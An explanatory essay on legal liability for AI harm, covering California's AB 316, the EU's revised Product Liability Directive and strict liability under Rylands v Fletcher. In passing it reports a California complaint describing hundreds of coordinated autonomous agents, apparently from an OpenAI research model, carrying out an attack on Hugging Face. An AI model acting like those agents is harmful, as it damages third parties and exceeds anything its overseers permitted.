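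Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Courts sometimes excuse a careless person when someone else's free and deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the harm, and a company could try to present its AI agents as that someone else. AB 316 blocks this argument without settling whether the agents acted freely, or acted at all. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026, Wall Street Journal) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta taking the same position on OpenAI: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

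The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, because it makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they took every care. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

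Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. It would have been little use to Hugging Face anyway, because it compensates only individuals, and because OpenAI never put the research model that did most of the damage on the market.

Courts could assign liability in this way long before software existed. Under the common law, a tiger's keeper is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. The judges did not need to consider whether water acts as a tiger does, at least in the sense that animals act. California's complaint also leaves open who acted, referring in one sentence to both "OpenAI’s attack on Hugging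 Face" and the coordinated actions of hundreds of autonomous agents. A judge could rule for either side without deciding whether OpenAI or the agents carried out the attack.
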